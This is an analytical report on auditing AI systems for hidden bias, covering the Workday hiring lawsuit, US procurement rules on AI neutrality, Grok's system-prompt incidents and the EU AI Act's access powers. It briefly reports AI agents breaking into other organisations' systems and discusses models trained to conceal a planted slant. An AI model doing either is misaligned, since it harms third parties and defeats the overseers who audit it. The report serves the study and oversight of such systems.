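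Three more applicants have since joined him as named plaintiffs. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that in June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law go ahead. Under that law, a vendor can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, without proof that its customer is liable.

The lawsuit concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares an applicant's skills with a job's requirements, Spotlight rates how well an application fits a job, and Fetch suggests people for open jobs, including past applicants. Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024.

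The features are probably not all language models. The court's descriptions don't identify any of them as one, and software could match skills to job adverts long before language models became common. The case still matters for language models because the rulings depend on what a product does in hiring, who controls the records and why the vendor tested it, none of which changes if a language model produces the score. The evidence might be even harder to collect for a product built on another company's model, because that company would hold some of it.

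No court has decided whether the features discriminate. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In July 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling that federal age law allows job applicants to bring disparate impact claims.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's latest filings, from November 10. The company asked Lin to break up the age group and to stop the plaintiffs from representing nationwide classes, which it says could include millions of applicants. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

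### The discovery order of May 29, 2026

A court's power to compel evidence helps only if someone uses it competently. The plaintiffs had first asked for Workday's audit documents a year earlier. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles discovery disputes in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, asked both sides for fuller arguments by June 2025. The plaintiffs filed the motion that she eventually decided in April 2026. In the meantime, Law360 reports, Lin remarked that their lawyers seemed to have been "asleep at the wheel".

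Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers if they were made for the purpose of legal advice, but it doesn't normally protect the underlying facts. The plaintiffs argued that Workday's bias-testing data, code and results were technical material that didn't become privileged just because lawyers were involved.

Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain why Beeler disagreed. Workday had stated that its lawyers curated the data, that the tests were for legal advice rather than business purposes, and that it had not submitted the data to a regulator. It supported this with a declaration from one of its lawyers.

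The curation was decisive, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*. Beeler relied on a 2004 ruling from Georgia, which held that raw data isn't privileged but that a lawyer's choices about what data to compile and how to analyse it can be, because they reveal the lawyer's thinking. Suppose a vendor's lawyers pick 50,000 records from a million and compare older and younger applicants for sales jobs. Their choice suggests where they think the company is vulnerable. The comparison might also produce an impact ratio of 0.70, which an outside auditor would want to know, but Beeler's ruling protects results as well as data and code.

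Workday had advertised its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", and the plaintiffs argued that this waived the privilege. Beeler held that mentioning the "mere existence" of the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive it. Workday had also shared HiredScore's 2023 test data for Spotlight with an external auditor, but the plaintiffs' argument based on this failed too. Houston Harbaugh warns that Workday would risk losing the privilege if it used favourable test results in its defence.

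Workday had to produce applicants' records only if they were in its "possession, custody, or control". CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) quotes Workday's standard contract, under which each customer owns its own content. The contract lets Workday disclose this content when the law requires it, and the plaintiffs argued that a court order would meet this condition. But Favro notes in *AI Governance* that the contract also lets customers ask a court to block the disclosure. Beeler concluded that Workday had no legal right to get the records on demand, and so did not control them.

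The plaintiffs had also subpoenaed other organisations for applicant data, and some replied that the plaintiffs should ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to work together on the problem but did not order a solution. She also declined to rule on a request for applicants' names, because the plaintiffs had admitted they did not need them.

**Workday's own workforce.** Workday did have to hand over its documents for the federal office that oversees government contractors and its EEO-1 reports, which show a company's workforce by job category, sex and race. Beeler found them relevant because Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring, so they could show whether Workday knew of possible disparities. These documents are a poor substitute for applicant data. An EEO-1 report counts employees, not rejected applicants, and doesn't record age or disability.

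Lin upheld the order on June 24, calling it "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law". The order doesn't bind other courts, and a vendor with a different testing programme could lose the same argument. Favro contrasts the order with a copyright case against OpenAI, where a court refused to protect a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs because it was a business document that lawyers had played little part in. Such a spreadsheet looks much like the record of a black-box audit. Whether a company can keep an audit of a language model secret may therefore depend more on who designed the audit, and why, than on what it contains.

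### Secret tests and scattered records

The order allows a vendor to test its product for bias, tell customers that it does so, and withhold the results from the people the product screens. The plaintiffs can still run their own analysis, but the records they need are spread among Workday's customers. Workday says the proposed classes involve hundreds of employers. Seyfarth's *Andy Scroggins Discusses Workday Dispute Signaling Shift in AI Bias Litigation* (2025) notes that Workday had suggested subpoenaing employers for applicant data.

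Applicants also can't easily tell which employers to ask, because each customer decides whether to switch on Workday's AI features. When the plaintiffs proposed letting applicants choose from a list of Workday's customers, the company objected that this would harm those customers. HR Dive reports that in August 2025 the judge let Workday give an outside administrator a list of the employers that had enabled the features. The administrator would then check whether each applicant could join the case.

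Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the discovery data doesn't include it, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the outcomes. If that is right, more than 15,000 people have joined an age claim that the plaintiffs' expert has not tested statistically.

Workday also argues that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This does show that a rejection alone is weak evidence that the software was responsible. It doesn't show that the software is fair, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly have been unsuccessful everywhere. A useful comparison would cover all applicants, including the successful ones:

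change in gap = (younger rate − older rate) with the feature − (younger rate − older rate) without it

Suppose employers that use the feature advance 30% of younger applicants and 20% of older ones, while similar employers without it advance 30% and 27%. The gap is 10 points with the feature and 3 without, so the feature is associated with a gap 7 points wider. This comparison requires applicants' ages and outcomes from both groups of employers, and the groups have to be alike in other ways.

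A paired test would avoid much of the difficulty, because an expert who could submit invented applications to the three features would need neither the lawyers' test data nor real applicants' records. None of the disputes Beeler decided involved this kind of access. But the expert would need the versions and settings that employers used over the six years the proposed classes cover, and Workday may not be able to recreate them all.

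Employers could make outside checks easier when they buy the software. CDF Labor Law, which advises employers, suggests that they negotiate rights to their own applicant and scoring data and to the results of any bias tests. An employer with those rights could examine its own hiring without suing anyone, although a court could order it to hand over what it found.

### Whether secrecy encourages testing

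The main argument for privilege is that companies will test less if their results can be used against them. A vendor that tests for bias and finds it has created evidence for a future plaintiff. Privilege lets the vendor ask its lawyers frankly how serious the problem is and what to do about it. The worry is realistic, since some New York employers paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. But nobody has measured how much less companies would test without privilege, and they would still have a reason to test, because they can be liable for a disparity they never looked for.

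Secrecy also makes the tests less useful. A customer who reads that a vendor tests for bias can't tell whether the vendor found nothing or found a serious problem and kept selling the product. Outsiders also can't judge whether the tests were any good. In 2025, Workday told the court that it had no data on which groups the people in its evaluation data belonged to. It could still have tested for bias in other ways, such as estimating sex and race from names, but such estimates are often wrong and reveal little about disability.

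The conditions for privilege may even discourage companies from fixing bias. Workday limited its results to people who needed them to give legal advice, so an engineer who could fix a biased feature might never see them. A company that shared the results to improve its product would find it harder to argue that their purpose was purely legal.

Privilege for lawyers' own investigations seems reasonable if outsiders can get the data to run a separate test, but it is much harder to defend when they can't, as in this case. Houston Harbaugh, which represents employers, recommends keeping confidential tests for legal advice separate from routine tests for regulators. A law could require the routine tests and make their results available to regulators or the public, while leaving the confidential tests protected. Without such a law, a company that follows the firm's advice has little reason to do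 more routine testing than it must.

### What a regulator can demand

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand documents while it is still deciding whether to bring a case, without waiting for somebody to notice a harm and sue. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI on October 14, 2026. A spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

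The FTC has not published the demands. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, relies on one unnamed source, who said that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC asked for marketing materials, details of privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards. The source also said that the FTC planned to question senior executives and to send demands to other AI organisations later.

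The reported subjects do not include unequal treatment of groups. The request for marketing materials shows how the FTC could still investigate it, because the agency can act against deceptive claims. If a developer advertised its model as unbiased, the FTC could ask for its evidence. In Mobley's case, Workday's public statements about testing did not give the plaintiffs access to the test results. The FTC might also be refused such results, since a government demand for documents doesn't normally override attorney-client privilege.

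Regulators' priorities also change with governments. The EEOC, the obvious agency to investigate bias in hiring software, backed Mobley in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the guidance the agency cited in his support has since been deleted, and that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Applicants can still sue over disparate impact, but they have to gather the evidence themselves.

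## The US government as buyer: checking models through paperwork

A buyer can ask for evidence before it signs a contract, without suing anyone or opening an investigation. The US federal government has more bargaining power than most buyers, and since December 2025 it has required its agencies to check the language models they buy for ideological bias. The agencies do this mainly by reading documents the seller provides.

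### Two principles and a list of documents

The requirement comes from Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office that oversees agency spending, then issued instructions in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memorandum sets out two principles.

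The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

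A developer may therefore give a model a political slant if it discloses the slant. The second principle is mainly about deliberate, hidden bias. Black-box tests often can't show whether a slant is deliberate, so it makes sense for OMB to ask how the developer built the model.

The principles are a poor fit for other hidden biases. Rickman found that Gemma tended to leave women's health needs out of care summaries, a bias that was not partisan and probably not intended. An agency could argue that such a summary isn't truthful, but OMB doesn't require anyone to compare how a model treats different groups.

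Agencies have to request four things from every seller: an acceptable use policy, a summary document called a model, system or data card, guides for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. A card often describes the training, known risks and benchmark scores. But OMB doesn't require a bias test, so an agency could collect all four without seeing results from one. Users should notice political rants and report them, even if the reporting channel is just an ordinary inbox, but they are much less likely to notice a bias that shows only across many answers.

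An agency that wants more assurance can ask for more, and OMB suggests that this may be necessary for models the public will use.

| Subject | What an agency may also request |
|---|---|
| Training and instructions | Steps that affect factual accuracy, system prompts, content filters, adversarial testing for bias, training done abroad, and changes made to comply with other governments' rules |
| Test results | The vendor's bias tests and how it ran them, and benchmark scores for bias, honesty, helpfulness or accuracy |
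| Customer controls | Ways to add the agency's own instructions, tools for comparing models, and features that show where an answer came from |
| Changes by an intermediary | System prompts, filters or further tuning that a seller has added to another company's model |

Casper and colleagues call all of this outside-the-box access. OMB advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requirements that would force a vendor to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. Lacking such data probably matters little for measuring a political slant, because the slant appears in the model's answers. It matters more for finding out whether somebody planted a slant and trained the model to conceal it. Judging by the 2025 auditing game, the training data would help most with that, but OMB's lists cover descriptions of the data and training, not the data itself.

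Agencies often buy models through resellers, or as part of a larger software product. OMB acknowledges that what an agency can learn then depends on whether the developer will cooperate through the intermediary. The intermediary can disclose its own system prompt and filters, but it may know no more than the agency about how the developer trained the model. OMB leaves agencies to "consider these nuances" and doesn't say what to do if the developer refuses.

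The requirements don't apply to national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow them for those systems where feasible. Models under a free, open-source licence are also exempt, but agencies should still look into them before use. The requirements also don't cover a contractor's incidental use of AI for its own administration.

Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. They should make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. A council that finds a bias in its note-taking tool usually has no such power. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

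### What developers' own tests measure

OMB's example of a bias test uses "prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". Two large developers published tests of political bias shortly before the memorandum came out, and one of those tests used such pairs.

OpenAI described its test in October 2025. The test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question, worded from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 then scored the answers from 0 (no sign of bias) to 1, checking for five faults: stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing to answer without good reason.

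OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than their predecessors. The models stayed close to neutral on mildly worded prompts and did worse on charged ones, especially those with a liberal slant. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias.

The 0.01% figure is a share of all ChatGPT answers, and most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a thousand concerned a political subject, 0.01% of all answers would equal 10% of the political ones.

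Anthropic's November 2025 test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt might ask for an essay in favour of a policy and the other for an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers on whether the tested model had helped equally well with both prompts, whether it had acknowledged opposing views, and whether it had refused.

By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of cases, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 Maverick in 66%. If each score is a simple share of the 1,350 pairs, the margin of error for the top four is about one point either way, so their order means little. Llama's score is too far below the others for chance to explain the difference.

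The comparison also wasn't quite like for like, because Anthropic used system prompts with Grok, Llama and its own models but not with GPT-5 or Gemini. An agency that uses Claude through another company's product also gets that company's system prompt, so Claude's score may not hold there.

A model that grades answers might favour its own style or politics. Anthropic checked for this by having GPT-5 grade the same answers, and the two graders agreed about even-handedness in 92% of cases. Human graders agreed with one another in only 85%. The models' agreement is good evidence that another grader would produce similar scores, but weaker evidence that the scores are right, because models trained on similar text may share a mistaken idea of what a balanced answer looks like.

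Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so an agency with black-box access could repeat the test on the product it is about to buy, using its own settings. OpenAI published its criteria and some sample prompts, but not the full set. Nobody outside OpenAI can check its figure for real conversations, because that figure depends on users' private messages.

In both cases, a buyer also can't tell how many versions of a test the developer tried before publishing one, or whether the developer has since trained its models on similar prompts. Both tests concentrate on US politics and on single questions, so they would not detect a slant that emerges over a long conversation or on a subject they don't cover.

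### What vendors write when asked

The documents in OMB's lists are useful only if vendors put something informative in them. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined the AI FactSheet, a form that US state and local governments use for the same purpose. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public bodies, wrote the form, which has 23 open questions for vendors to answer about a product. The researchers rated 39 completed forms and interviewed ten officials and nine people who worked for vendors.

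Two of the researchers scored each form from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information), using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. 22 forms got the lowest score for information on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods".

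Test results were just as scarce. Vendors gave no performance results in 21 forms, 18 of which named a measure, such as accuracy, without a figure. Vendors who gave figures seldom explained what they had tested. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which a buyer can't interpret without knowing the questions. None of the reported tests used a public dataset, so no buyer could repeat one. Another vendor said it handled algorithmic bias through "a mandatory human review process", which is unlikely to reveal a difference between groups.

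The interviews help explain why. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, so vendors treated them partly as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" that saw its product. Vendors also feared that competitors would use public records laws to obtain anything they told a government. Many had also built their products on models such as GPT-4 and didn't know what was in the training data.

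The federal government can reduce the first two problems by making disclosure a condition of payment and keeping the documents confidential. It can't do much about the third without the developer's help. Federal results might therefore be better, but nobody has yet published a comparable study of the documents produced under OMB's rules. Kuehnert and colleagues measured how much vendors disclosed, not whether it was true, and they examined only 39 of the forms that hundreds of vendors have filled in.

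Officials still found the forms useful for starting a conversation. One described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the city not to use the answer as a "gotcha". Other officials had little interest in technical detail, and one said, "I don't care about the programming". Kuehnert and colleagues advise governments not to rely on the forms for technical evaluation and to combine them with independent audits, pilot projects or tests of the system. This seems right, since a form can't show whether a vendor has overlooked a bias in its own product.

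### The right to test the product in use

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, has added a contract clause that includes a right to test. GSA issued the final text at the end of September 2026, after two drafts that year. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, ahead of a formal rulemaking process.

Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may run its own automated tests on a language model for bias, untruthful answers, safety problems, "unsolicited ideological content" or anything else it considers relevant. Zava (2026) writes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the government can test the product as agencies use it, and that the contractor must make its best efforts to provide the necessary tools.

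This is only black-box access, but it covers the whole product, including the vendor's system prompt and filters. The researchers who tested hiring models with matched résumés did not have that access. The word "bias" is also broad enough to cover more than politics. An agency that summarises benefit claims with a language model could use this right to run Rickman's paired test, with claims that differ only in the claimant's sex.

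Contractors must also provide, on request, documentation and the testing methods they use in connection with the Unbiased AI Principles, as Will (2026) notes in *‘Hallelujah’*. They must report any change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful within seven days of identifying it. If a product retrieves documents or takes several steps to reach an answer, they must supply a summary of the steps it records. Zava quotes the clause's caveat that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

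Companies objected to much of the wording in the first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It required contractors to make commercial efforts to keep an AI system neutral, and named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma. GSA removed the example in June. The June draft instead listed ways to introduce a slant, such as the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes several concessions to vendors in the same draft.

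| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | No manipulation in favour of dogmas, with diversity, equity and inclusion as the example | The same ban without the example, plus a list of ways to introduce a slant | No ban on partisan judgments, but reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Documents | On request, including known biases and how the vendor tests for them | An exception for trade secrets | Still on request, including testing methods |
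| Suspending the product | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes an industry coalition as saying that contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" when another company provides the model. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything those models do, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected that the publisher of an open model might have no dealings with the government.

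GSA compromised. The main contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause, but must now use "best efforts" in vetting its AI subcontractors. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that do AI work on a model that processes government data, and can show compliance partly through their written assurances. The clause doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally.

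The final text therefore contains a weaker promise of neutrality, but the government kept its right to test. That is a reasonable trade for finding hidden bias, because an agency learns very little from a vendor's promise to be neutral, while testing the working product can reveal a bias the vendor doesn't know about. But the agency needs a test to run. Zava, who advises private buyers to copy the clause, calls extra time to evaluate a model "just a countdown" if the buyer has no test.

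### A slant that changes overnight

Even if a vendor describes its product accurately on the day of the sale, the agency's information can be wrong a week later. The clearest examples come from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

On May 14, 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation early that morning to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to review such changes more strictly and to publish its prompts.

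On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic comments. A few days earlier, xAI had instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. In its apology, the company blamed a software change that was active for 16 hours and exposed the bot to old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. The instructions also made Grok more likely to echo the extreme posts it was replying to.

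xAI said the language model underlying its Grok bot had not changed in July. A bias test of that model from June would still have been accurate, but it would not have predicted the bot's behaviour in July. Four months later, Anthropic's test gave the newer Grok 4 one of the highest scores for even-handedness. Such a score applies only to the model with the system prompt used in the test, and anyone who can edit the prompt can make the score obsolete.

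The bot on X was a consumer product, and xAI could give a version for agencies different instructions. xAI announced products for government customers less than a week after the July incident. Those products also depend on instructions that xAI can change.

GSA's seven-day deadline is too slow for an incident like the one in July. If a federal product behaved that way for 16 hours, the vendor could comply with the clause by telling the agency six days after it ended. Users would probably complain much sooner. The greater risk is a subtler change, such as summaries that describe one party's bills a little more favourably, because it may go unnoticed. The seven days begin only when the vendor identifies the change, so a vendor that doesn't test for bias may never have anything to report.

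An agency could look for such changes with its own regular tests. Suppose it sends the product 400 new pairs of political prompts every night, and normally 5% of the pairs, or about 20, get uneven treatment. Chance alone would rarely push the number above 33. If a new system prompt doubled the rate to 10%, about 40 pairs would get uneven treatment, and the agency would probably notice the next morning. If the rate rose only to 6%, the agency would need two or three weeks of results to be reasonably sure.

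Vendors also replace models entirely. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in Anthropic's test, was due to retire on November 30, 2026, after 61 days' notice. GSA's clause requires contractors to make reasonable efforts to let an agency try a successor alongside the old model for at least 30 days if the successor is a major version, or 15 if it is a minor one. When another company controls the retirement date, the contractor only has to tell the agency within five business days of learning it and use its best efforts to provide access to the successor once it is available.

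### Whether neutrality has a measure

The government's argument for the rule is strongest when it speaks as a customer. The executive order says the government should be hesitant to regulate what private AI models do, but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. One slanted model could affect thousands of government documents without any reader noticing. *Advising or Convincing?* gives this concern some support, as it found that models sometimes offer one-sided criticism without disclosing a view.

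OMB also asks mostly for disclosure, and an agency can learn something from a vendor's test results without first settling what neutrality means.

It is difficult for an agency to decide whether a model has failed. The GPT-5 models were the least biased OpenAI had measured on its own test, but GPT-5 came fifth out of six on Anthropic's. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI compared GPT-5 with its own older models and looked for different faults. An agency ruling on GPT-5's neutrality could therefore support either answer with a published test.

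The two principles can also conflict. A model that wrote equally persuasive essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would do well on symmetry but badly on truth-seeking. Somebody has to decide which questions have a factual answer and which need a balanced one, and on contested subjects that decision is political.

Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, told Will that GSA's retreat from the principles showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but objects that nobody has defined "unsolicited ideological content". Officials could use the phrase to exclude a vendor whose answers they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final wording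 makes this harder than the drafts did but doesn't rule it out.

Their worry is reasonable because the auditor is a government with its own political interests. Both drafts also let GSA test products without telling the vendor in advance which benchmarks it would use. Secret prompts make it harder for a vendor to prepare a model for the test, but they also prevent outsiders from checking whether the test is slanted. GSA could publish the topics and scoring rules and keep only the prompts secret. Otherwise, if an agency suspends a product, the vendor may have no way to tell whether the test was fair.

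## The European Union's AI Act: who must check and who may demand access

GSA's testing clause covers only products that US agencies buy. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to private companies as well as public bodies, and lets authorities examine systems they have not bought. But it leaves most of the checking to the companies that build the systems. In July 2026, the EU also postponed the duties most relevant to hidden bias until December 2027.

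### Who has to look for bias

The Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act (archived by AGORA as *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*) lists most of them by use, including tools that filter job applications, assess eligibility for public benefits or rank emergency patients.

Article 10 requires the vendor of such a system to examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to act on what it finds. Article 9 requires the vendor to test the system against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups and doesn't specify which measure to use, whereas New York prescribes the impact ratio.

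Under Article 43, for hiring and every other non-biometric use in Annex III, the vendor then checks its own documentation and quality controls and declares that it complies. An outside certifier may have to examine biometric systems, such as face recognition, and products that already need certification, such as medical devices.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and how people can complain. A deployer can complete this assessment on paper, without running any paired tests.

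Article 6(3) exempts systems from these duties if they do only preparatory work for a decision and don't profile people. The vendor of a tool like Magic Notes could claim this exemption in the EU by arguing that the tool only summarises notes.

### A ranking tool for an employment service

Suppose a public employment service buys a tool that ranks jobseekers for each vacancy, and the vendor built the tool on another company's language model. Once all the rules apply, the three organisations will have these duties:

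| Who owes it | To whom | What | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Vendor | Documentation of what the model can and can't do, with the type and origin of its training data | 53(1)(b) |
| Developer | Vendor | Information, technical access and help, as the two agree in writing | 25(4) |
| Vendor | Employment service | Instructions that cover known risks and, "when appropriate", how well the tool works for particular groups | 13 |
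| Employment service | Vendor | Reports of risks it notices in use | 26(5) |
| Employment service | National authority | The results of its fundamental-rights assessment | 27(3) |
| Employment service | Jobseekers | Notice that the tool helps to make decisions about them | 26(11) |

Information about bias can get lost at each step. Annex XI requires the developer to record how it looked for identifiable biases in its data, but that record is for the authorities. Annex XII, which lists what vendors receive, covers the type and origin of the data and how the developer curated it. A vendor could therefore have to examine its tool for bias without learning what the developer had found.

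The written agreement could fill this gap. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explicitly includes suppliers of AI models in this duty and adds fines for breaking it. But the two companies still have to agree on what information is necessary, and a small vendor has little leverage over a large developer.

The employment service has no right to demand access directly from the developer. It must take the vendor's information into account in its own assessment, so if the vendor decided that results by group were not "appropriate" to include, the assessment would probably omit them too.

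The service knows which jobseekers the tool ranked highly and who they are. A new Article 4a lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias if this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. It doesn't oblige them to look, and it bars other parties from accessing the data. Read literally, the article would let the service measure an ethnic gap itself but not pass the records to the vendor or an independent auditor. Sex and age don't count as sensitive data here, so the restriction doesn't apply to them.

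If the service used a general-purpose chatbot to rank jobseekers instead of buying a dedicated tool, it would take on the vendor's duties. The chatbot's supplier would then have to help the service, including by giving it access for testing, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, which it could do with a sentence in its terms of use.

### What authorities may demand

Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with the law. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models. It also supervises most products whose vendor developed the underlying model, but not the employment service's tool, because different companies made the tool and the model.

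The table summarises the powers in the European Commission's *Article 74*, *Article 91* and *Article 92*, and in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*.

| Who may ask | For what | On what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority (74(12)) | The vendor's documentation and its training, validation and test data | The authority needs them for its task |
| Market surveillance authority (74(13)) | The system's source code | The authority gives reasons, needs the code to assess compliance, and has found tests and checks based on the vendor's data and documents insufficient |
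| Equality body or other protector of fundamental rights (77(1)) | Documents kept under the Act, through the market surveillance authority | The body needs them for its legal mandate |
| The same body (77(3)) | A technical test of a high-risk system, which the market surveillance authority organises | The documents don't settle whether someone has broken the law on fundamental rights |
| AI Office (91) | Documents and information from a model's developer | The AI Office needs them to assess compliance, and states its purpose and legal basis |
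| AI Office (92) | Access to the model, through a programming interface, source code or other means | The AI Office has consulted a board of member states, and either lacks enough information to assess compliance or is investigating a systemic risk |

A language model's source code shows almost nothing about how the model treats women or older applicants, because that depends on the weights. An authority that suspects bias in the employment service's tool would learn more from a paired test. Article 74(5) lets the authority use some general market surveillance powers remotely, including the power to obtain samples under a cover identity. A cover identity would make it harder for a vendor to recognise the auditor and give the auditor fairer answers.

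The vendor can't hand over the developer's training data if it never had that data. Under Article 75(3), a national authority that can't finish its investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

The AI Office can demand much more access to the model itself. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), an evaluation may include access to the weights and the hosting infrastructure, and as much access as the developer's own employees have. The European Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with model developers in at least the previous 12 months.

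It is less clear whether the AI Office could use this power to investigate bias. The Act doesn't require developers of general-purpose models to ensure equal treatment of groups, so a difference in how a model treats men and women would not in itself be a breach. The AI Office would probably have to argue that the bias was a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from one of the most capable models. Recital 110 mentions harmful bias and discrimination in this context, so a strong bias in a model used across Europe might qualify, though a small average difference like the one Rickman found in Gemma's care summaries probably would not.

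### What applies in December 2026

| Duty or power | Start date |
|---|---|
| Developers' duties for general-purpose models (53, 55) | August 2, 2025 |
| AI Office's powers to demand information, evaluate models and fine developers (91, 92, 101) | August 2, 2026 |
| Vendors' and deployers' duties for hiring, benefits and other Annex III uses | December 2, 2027, postponed from August 2, 2026 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028, postponed from August 2, 2027 |

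Systems already on the market when their rules start to apply are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. If the employment service's tool goes on sale before December 2027, the vendor and the service have until August 2, 2030 to comply, because a public authority uses it. A similar tool for private recruiters would have no final deadline. The Act doesn't say whether replacing the underlying language model, which vendors often do, counts as a significant change.

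The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests also covered external evaluation. None of these reports mentions bias. The AI Office appears not to have evaluated a model under Article 92 yet.

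Many national authorities may not be ready to enforce the high-risk duties when those duties begin to apply. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would act as their contact point, a step due in August 2025 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission's new enforcement team has 38 people (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

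### External evaluators and three levels of access

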